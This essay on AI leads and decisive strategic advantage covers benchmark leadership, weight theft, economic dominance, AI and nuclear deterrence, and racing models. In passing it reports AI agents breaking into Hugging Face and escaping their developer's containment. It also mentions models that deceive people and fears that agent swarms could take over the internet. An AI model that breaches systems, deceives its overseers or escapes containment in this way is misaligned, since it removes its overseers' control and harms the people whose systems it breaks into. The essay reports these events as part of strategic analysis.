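The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into one index and records which model is at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

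The company with the top model sometimes replaces it with a newer one, so a new leader doesn't always mean that a competitor has caught up. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. In Epoch's data, the first model from another company to beat GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5's release. Anthropic took 56 days to pass GPT-5.2 Pro and 84 days to pass GPT-5.4 Pro. By this measure, OpenAI's lead over its closest competitor ranged from about two to three and a half months.

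Epoch counts any improvement as a change of leader, even if it is well within the margin of error. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, but each score had an uncertainty range more than ten points wide, so nobody could tell from the scores which model was better.

Followers with fewer resources are further behind. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. The gap looks larger in points than in months, because eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When the best models improve quickly, a follower can be many points behind leaders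 that were at its level only recently.

The lag also depends on the task. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap between open and closed models in hacking, a skill that matters for a decisive advantage. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models from most of 2025 had lagged by six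 to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

AISI warned that this trend might not continue. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and nobody knew how soon open models would match them. The first evidence came when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser.

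Kokotajlo's original argument gives a range of about four months to three years, and today's leads are near or just below the short end. The four-month figure assumes progress a hundred times faster than during the Industrial Revolution. If his correction is right, the leads would also have to last through the acceleration.

### Leads the public can't see

Public models may be a poor guide to what AI companies have internally. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners were already using it to fix flaws before any public release. In June, 21 major organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch's index had no score for the model, so anyone using the index to rank Anthropic that spring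 would have left out its most important system.

Leaders and followers can both hide their best models, so the gap between their public models may overstate or understate the real one. A company might also release early because it needs customers, or late because it is still testing for safety, so the time between two releases partly reflects these decisions.

*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, an apparent lag of four months could be nearly eight. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly.

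A follower's progress may also depend partly on the leader's products. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Decoder discusses this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. If the leader stopped selling access to its best model, rivals could no longer collect that model's answers for training. The leader would lose revenue, but its lead might prove longer than the public record suggested.

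### Whether AI-assisted research widens leads

Faster research doesn't lengthen a lead if the follower soon gets the same help. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. Three months later, the follower reaches the same point and its research doubles in speed too. By then the leader has done work that would once have taken six months, but the follower can now do that work in three. The leader is still three months ahead, although a three-month lead now represents twice as much research.

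If the follower never gets help from AI researchers, perhaps because it has too few chips to run them in large numbers, the gap widens quickly. After a year, the leader has done 24 months of ordinary work and the follower 12. Adding the original three-month gap brings the total to 15 months.

So far there is little sign that leads are widening, and Chan and colleagues don't think automation has sped up research enough yet for an intelligence explosion. In Epoch's data, the five longest periods a model has spent at the top since GPT-4's all began in 2024 or 2025. Leading companies have similar tools at similar times, so AI could be speeding up all of them without helping any one of them pull ahead. The data end in June 2026, and if a company releases models more often, each will spend less time at the top even if the company's real lead is growing.

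Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. Grace noted that before crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar speed. On this view, similar companies would have short leads until crossover, so short leads today are only weak evidence about what would happen after it.

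### Stealing the leader's model

A single theft can also end a lead. A trained model consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy as files. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough suitable chips to run them, whereas a country that steals the design of a nuclear bomb still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, which is one reason the Soviet Union needed years to build its own. One participant in the reading group similarly remarked that a country that wanted to leave a shared international AI project and start its own might only have to steal some thumb drives.

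A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. If progress is ten times faster than usual and the theft takes a month to carry out and put to use, the stolen model is behind by ten months of progress at the usual pace. But the thief can also use the model to do research, which speeds up its own progress. A rival that steals a model just after crossover could be competitive again within days.

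Bostrom thought that even a follower who watched the leader closely might need months to change its approach. A reading-group participant asked why the follower couldn't just run the leader's code. Another replied, years later, that the follower might take a while to accept that the leader's method was better, and that the code might depend on the leader's particular computers. Large AI developers now use broadly similar methods and chips, so a follower that stole the leader's code would probably need less time to switch than Bostrom expected.

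Kokotajlo thinks that stealing the leader's secrets will become much harder once AI does the research, as he argued in comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a post by the research organization Forethought. Few if any humans would know the secrets, spies couldn't take jobs in a company staffed by AI, and the leader's AI would be better at computer security than the attackers. He also expects that stopping the AI workers from leaking secrets won't be hard. That assumption looks weaker after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because a developer that can't reliably contain its agents can't be sure they won't leak its secrets.

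Perfect security against theft wouldn't remove the competition. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which proposes a national project to build superintelligence, calls Chinese developers "genuine contenders, even absent espionage" and cites Chinese infrastructure investments of roughly $250 billion, adjusted for local prices. Forethought's author also doubts that theft accounts for much of the spread of technology. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on each answer. The author thinks this alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

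### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone if its economy became far larger than all the others combined. In a post, Forethought examines whether this is economically possible, leaving aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent it.

For a long time, economies have doubled in size about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the richer one stays richer by the same proportion. But if AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce still more output. Growth then keeps getting faster, and the richer country's proportional lead can grow. Most economists, however, do not expect AI to speed up growth by much.

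In this scenario, a modest difference in size can become enormous. If two countries are on the same path and one is 50% larger, the smaller one is 14 years behind at today's growth of about 3% a year. If it is still 14 years behind when output is doubling every two years, the larger country will be seven doublings ahead, with an economy 128 times as large. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the distance grows even though the gap in time stays the same.

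Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or group of countries would therefore have to start with more than half of world output. The author thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold with industrialization. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would be 72% of the world total. The same increase would give China two thirds.

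The comparison with Britain is loose. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% over the four centuries to 1900, and the rise began long before industrialization. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so a coalition wouldn't need a similar rise.

No country makes everything it needs, so without trade America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. One view is that a leader might still accept a large temporary loss, since an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon make up for it.

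Imitation is the objection the author takes most seriously. AI can give excellent advice, but for some time it will need people, machines and raw materials to carry it out, and most of these are outside the United States. If American AI companies compete for customers, they will sell their services to, say, German factories, which will use them to build better robots, and those robots will build the next ones in Germany too. Each sale makes America richer but reduces its share of the world economy. To keep that share from falling, the American government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable business.

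The author tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely such effort is an American-led coalition that extends today's chip export restrictions to hold back authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. Coalition members would have some reason for caution, because if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. The author thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could overcome this fear.

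Kokotajlo thought a lead in AI could give even a fairly small country a decisive advantage. He argued that engineers elsewhere would need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. The author replied that if AI can design things 100 times faster, it should also copy them 100 times faster, because someone copying a product starts with more clues than its inventor had. But Kokotajlo was imagining followers without superintelligence, while the author was imagining a China only six months behind and a Europe that used AI from both China and the leading country.

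They came closer to agreeing after clearing this up. The author accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be worth as much as having a thousand times more researchers who each think four times faster, and that copying might then be too slow. But the author thought that if AI stopped improving before the new factories and robots spread, the followers could get nearly equal AI and would have years to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the two stages to overlap, leaving the followers much less time.

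A temporary economic lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that was far ahead when large-scale industry in space became possible could claim vastly more energy than humanity now uses. Rivals that later matched its technology might still have almost none of the resources.

A single company would have an even harder task, because it would need a monopoly on the best AI and then, before losing it, more machines and factories than everyone else combined. The author puts the world's stock of these at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had a nine-month lead would have to double its stock every month to reach $512 trillion. The author originally estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. The author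 now finds the scenario more plausible, because the company might already have the much stronger AI that an intelligence explosion would produce.

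## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that attacked a nuclear power could lose its largest cities within an hour, even if its economy had outgrown everyone else's. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted to dominate the world would have to overpower all of them or persuade them to give in.

The main obstacle is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States protect it mainly by hiding some of their weapons, for example on submarines or on trucks that keep moving, so that an attacker can't destroy everything at once. Second-strike capability is the hardest test of a decisive strategic advantage because a state that has lost its air force, its satellites and half its army can still refuse an order if its surviving nuclear weapons can destroy the cities of whoever gave it.

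### What the threat of retaliation protects

Stanford political scientist James Fearon explains the logic of nuclear deterrence in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In earlier wars, an attacker usually had to defeat an army before it could threaten the people behind it, so the side with the bigger army and economy tended to win. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten those people without defeating the army first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Even with its far larger arsenal, the United States has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

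Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology at the White House National Security Council, made a similar point about Russia to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. Lalwani said that the United States has much stronger conventional forces, but Russia can always threaten to make a nuclear war or accident more likely on issues it cares about enough.

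Some disputes aren't worth a high risk of nuclear war. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain fought back without using them. A government would probably risk nuclear war to avoid conquest, but it might not to save a data centre. A power that wanted only to stop its rivals' most dangerous AI projects might therefore succeed without disarming them. But if the rivals believed that losing those projects meant losing their independence, they would accept a much higher risk of nuclear war.

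### How deterrence could fail

Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. It could try to find and destroy hidden weapons, disable the command system so that crews never receive an order to fire, or intercept missiles after launch.

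These methods work better together. Existing missile defences could not stop a full Russian attack, but they might stop a handful of missiles that survived a first strike. Disabling the command system would probably only delay retaliation. Fearon points out that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone restored communications.

The attacker might also coerce its rivals without a war. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib suggested in Lawfare that a country whose AGI could disable other arsenals might demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. Its rivals would first have to believe the threat, though, and a convincing demonstration might show them what to fix. For example, if a state proved that it could track one submarine, other navies would try to find out how.

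### Aschenbrenner's claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024) predicts that superintelligence would probably give an advantage "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". His main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's dug-in army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

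He then imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if takeoff were fast enough. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down.

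The calculation assumes that a lead of two or three years would last through the acceleration, an assumption Kokotajlo had already given up. The Gulf War is also a weak guide to nuclear war because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could let some Iraqi tanks escape and still win easily, but an attacker whose disarming strike missed even a few missiles could lose several cities.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had the large technological lead that Aschenbrenner describes, but it could not reliably find Iraq's mobile missile launchers. The hunt for them was the part of the war that most resembled a disarming strike. Coalition aircraft spent weeks searching for the launchers, which were firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. An official American study later found no firm proof that the aircraft had destroyed any of them, partly because Iraq had used good decoys. Sensors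 have improved greatly since then, and a superintelligence might improve them much further.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon thinks that AI would have to provide either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence to overcome nuclear deterrence, and he expects neither. In a disarming strike, thousands of sensors, missiles and computers, and the people who run them, would have to work as planned at almost the same moment while an enemy tried to confuse them. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, and because it would happen only once, engineers couldn't improve it through daily use as they can an air traffic system.

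The defender can also respond to each new danger. It can build decoys against better sensors and protect its command systems from hackers by disconnecting them from outside networks. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence has no basis for predicting it. If missile defences improve, a state can deliver nuclear weapons by other means. American missile defence appears to have been one reason Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

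Fearon complains that discussions of superintelligence can turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because someone can imagine an AI that gets around whatever the defender does. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers who control the weapons, but he doubts that nuclear deterrence would then be among humanity's five biggest problems.

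Fearon's complaint is fair, but the limits he says AI faces don't settle the matter. Random movement makes a submarine's future position unpredictable, but it doesn't help if the attacker can see where the submarine is now. His answer to better sensors relies partly on Edward Geist, who argues that some problems of combining sensor data are too complex for any computer to solve when the other side uses decoys well. But a problem that is unsolvable in general can still be manageable in the cases that arise, especially if the defender's decoys are bad or its crews are careless.

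### Six hidden submarines

To see why a disarming strike is so demanding, suppose a country has six nuclear-armed submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of neutralizing each one, independently of the others. The chance of neutralizing all six is 0.95^6, or about 74%, which leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one submarine survives and can retaliate. With a 99% chance against each submarine, the attacker would neutralize all six about 94% of the time. A 99% chance of neutralizing all six would require about a 99.8% chance against each.

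More targets make this harder. If the same country also had 50 hidden mobile launchers, and the attacker had a 99% chance of neutralizing each of those too, its chance of neutralizing all 56 targets would be 0.99^56, or about 57%.

Missile defence would help the attacker. Suppose again that there are only six submarines and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. Any surviving submarine fires 16 missiles, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of intercepting each missile. If one submarine survives, the chance that at least one of its missiles gets through is about 56%. Missile defence therefore cuts the overall chance of a nuclear explosion on the attacker's territory from about 6% to about 3%, but the attacker would still be risking the loss of one or more cities.

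All of these results assume that the attacker's chance of success against each submarine is independent of its success against the others. A single breakthrough could make that assumption false. Suppose a new kind of sensor has a 95% chance of revealing every submarine in the ocean and a 5% chance of revealing none, and the attacker can destroy whatever the sensor reveals. The attacker then has a 95% chance of neutralizing all six submarines, compared with 74% if it had an independent 95% chance against each one. The chance would still be 95% if the defender had sixty submarines.

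A countermeasure that protects all the submarines has the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker again has an independent 99% chance of neutralizing each submarine, but there is also a 20% chance that the defender has secretly found a way to hide them all. The chance of neutralizing all six falls from 94% to about 75%. Even a perfect weapon against unprotected submarines would raise it only to 80%. To exceed that, the attacker would have to find out what the defender is hiding.

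States have good reason to keep different kinds of nuclear forces, because a sensor that can find submarines might not find a missile truck in a tunnel. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, usually with only one on patrol, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten its deterrent much more than Russia's or America's.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Nuclear powers are already adapting to better American weapons. CGSR (2026), the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that Russia and China have been expanding and modernizing their nuclear forces for well over a decade, partly to ensure they could retaliate despite America's improving missile defences and long-range precision weapons. Leaders in both countries generally think the balance is moving in their favour. China has said in a government white paper, summarized by the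 Arms Control Association, that it is improving its early warning, its forces' ability to survive, and its missiles' ability to penetrate defences.

These responses have had decades to develop. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could disperse its weapons. Real missiles improved in small enough steps for rivals to protect their second strike, but AI might make the steps much larger.

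In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects the danger to come from falling costs as well as new inventions. He compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, building more missiles becomes the losing strategy. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A country without similar AI could then build more submarines and launchers, but its rival could neutralize each one for less than it cost to build.

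That estimate looks optimistic. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research takes 28% to 48% of spending and office work such as finance and law takes another 21% or 22%. Even if AI did all of this for free, total costs would fall by between about half and two thirds. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from production. Pimpale thinks some of it could, because production also employs engineers and many expensive parts are made from cheap materials. But when a government orders tens of thousands of interceptors, the design cost per interceptor is already low, so cheaper design would do less to lower the price of each one.

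The attacker would also keep this advantage only while its rival lacked similar AI. If the rival were seven months behind, the attacker would have about seven months' head start on projects that currently take years. Pimpale's argument is therefore much more convincing if the lead is long, or if AI has made construction extremely fast, than if leads and construction times are like today's.

Defenders build slowly too. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service. An attacker would still have to turn the science into equipment that works across whole oceans, but the defender couldn't assume that a submarine ordered today would stay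 hidden throughout its working life.

### How slowly armies change

In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies, which find uses almost everywhere, affect military power broadly but after long delays. Their main case is electricity. Much of its effect is indirect, because it first makes civilian industry more productive and the army then draws on that industry. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but radar did not become important in war until around 1940.

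If AI follows the same pattern, the first country to build AGI would not gain a dominant army that year. It would still have to design equipment, build factories, train soldiers and change its plans, often over the objections of officers who preferred the old ones. Fearon makes a similar point about drone swarms. Even a very good design becomes a military capability only after many small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

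Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), report that the Pentagon is mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that nuclear operations are a lower priority. The Pentagon used AI to support intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. These uses help in a war, but so far they are a long way from making it possible to disarm Russia.

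Unlike electricity, AI might design its own factories, write the specifications, run the simulations, manage the suppliers and operate the machines, so it could shorten many of the delays that held back earlier technologies. It could do less to speed up parliamentary approval of funding, or a test that takes a year because the equipment has to survive a year at sea.

Ding and Dafoe contrast general-purpose technologies with narrower ones such as nuclear weapons, which leaves a gap in the historical argument. The United States used an atomic bomb in war less than a month after first testing one. AI as a whole may change armies slowly, but it could still help invent a narrow weapon that has an immediate military effect. For example, a method of disabling command systems through software wouldn't require new industrial facilities such as shipyards.

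### Being able to strike and being sure of it

A state could be capable of a successful disarming strike without knowing it. In the submarine example, the attacker might really have a 99% chance of success against each vessel, and the defender might have no secret countermeasure. But if the attacker's leaders thought there was a 20% chance that the defender had one, they would put the chance of failure at 20% or more.

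AI could improve the leaders' estimate by running better simulations. Fearon replies that the simulations would depend on assumptions nobody could check against a real nuclear war, so it would be hard to tell whether added detail had made them more accurate. Like the operators of an AI built for a pivotal act, the leaders might have to trust a plan they couldn't fully check, with their own cities at stake.

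*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview with 80,000 Hours, argues that most leaders would attempt a disarming strike only if they were 100% certain of success, and that AI can't provide that certainty. It adds that military testing and planning would lag behind the technology even in a fast takeoff. But leaders probably accept more risk than this suggests. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and he ordered a naval blockade anyway because he thought doing nothing was worse.

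The same reasoning could affect a government that believed in the acute risk period. If its leaders thought a rival was about to build an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone, they might accept a 6% chance of losing several cities to stop it. Pimpale also thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken one of the moral reasons for restraint. The level of confidence needed to launch a strike can therefore vary, and people who are very afraid of AI may need less.

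A state can also lose confidence in its deterrent before anyone can destroy it. John Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI systems able to locate submarines reliably could undermine that confidence. In the same RAND collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong. Fear of losing a deterrent could lead to a preventive attack.

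Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger think the United States should prepare for this uncertainty instead of assuming that the first country to reach AGI will win. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy would not try to win the race or slow AI development. In RAND's later podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that because the competition is about expectations, countries may act unpredictably and misunderstand one another.

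The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached a compatible conclusion in August 2026. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes sets out five mechanisms through which the United States or China could gain or lose power as AGI emerges. New military capabilities are only one of them, and Stokes does not expect AGI to automatically lead to dominance. His view is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's but doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's scenario, because a mechanism that usually produces a modest advantage could produce a decisive one if a country gained a very long lead.

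### After a successful strike

A state that disarmed a rival would still have to police the rival's AI projects. The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a state with "wonder-weapons" would face several obstacles to turning military power into the political result it wants.

Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its armed forces are far weaker than those of the United States and Israel. Yet American and Israeli efforts to destroy its nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its nuclear programme have so far failed, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). A disarmed great power would have more territory than Iran in which to hide its computers, and many more engineers who knew how to use them.

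## The case for racing and its cost in safety

Even a government that doubts it could ever safely disarm a nuclear rival may want to build superintelligence first, because it fears what the rival would do with it. The case for racing rests on three claims: someone else will build superintelligence even if the leader slows down; it would be better for a cautious or democratic country to get it first than for a dictatorship to; and a country that is ahead can use its extra time to make its system safe.

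### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes all three claims in *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because he couldn't imagine it leaving something so powerful to a startup. His "Project" would move the leading researchers to a secure site, where their work would be harder for foreign spies to steal. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he also called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and electricity.

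In his view, a long lead lets the leader spend time on safety without losing the race. Suppose that during an intelligence explosion, the leader's researchers find a serious flaw that will take six months to fix. With an eight-month lead, they can fix it and still finish first. With a two-month lead, they have to choose between continuing with a flawed system and being overtaken by a rival whose system may have the same flaw.

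Aschenbrenner now has a financial stake in part of this argument. Soon after publishing, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. His stake is a reason to check the argument, though it doesn't make it wrong.

The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress set up this bipartisan commission about 25 years ago, when it was opening up trade with China, to monitor both China and the executive branch (ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* interviews two of its members). A month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that it had not yet changed policy much. Most people in Washington wanted a general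 technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. But by July 2025, the Trump administration had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example of why a reasonable government might do it. Suppose American leaders believe they would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they built one. If they hold back, they expect a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control. By their estimates, racing halves the chance of an outcome that bad, even though it puts all of humanity at risk.

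The example depends on the 20% staying the same whatever America does. If American restraint lowered China's chance of building superintelligence to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice.

### Amodei's coalition, from 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei proposed a more diplomatic version of the strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and scale up its AI quickly. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to compete. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

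Transformer reports that Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND. Journal of Political Risk's *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* identifies a new element in his version, which is to use AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, then use AI to get around their censorship and help their societies become democratic. An autocrat who understood the plan to democratize his country would have good reason to keep competing.

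Amodei's second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, argued in Semafor's summary that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei wanted to keep restricting chip exports because he thought China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

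By September, Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must improve their models more slowly. He says AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, and worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

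Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which can deceive people and act on their own. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

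He kept the China part of his strategy. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he still wants to withhold advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". He would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments if there were a way to check that they complied.

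Amodei wants more time than the American lead over Chinese models provides. He has put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies gave up a year or two of progress while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would be gone before the slowdown ended. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei recognizes that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. His plan therefore also needs either chip controls to hold China back or an agreement with Beijing.

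### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how much safety a leading team can maintain without losing the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

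Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by *d*. The leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake the leader, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with probability of about *s* − *d*, which is therefore also its expected payoff from competing.

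If the second team holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*. The second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will compete only if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *d*/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. If *d*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can choose total safety.

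With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the enmity is only 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The second team could then overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff would be 0.3, the same as it would get by holding back (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader chose a safety of 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety of 0.6, for an expected payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.48 for holding back.

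The formula supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain. But safety is also inversely proportional to enmity. If a country raised its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 through a campaign that also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable each team will turn out to be. They assume that every capability between zero and some maximum is equally likely. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these results:

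| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has to treat itself as average, so it gives up safety without knowing whether the race is close. Once teams know one another's capabilities, a leader with a rival just behind it has to take large risks. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, a race in which teams know one another's capabilities can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

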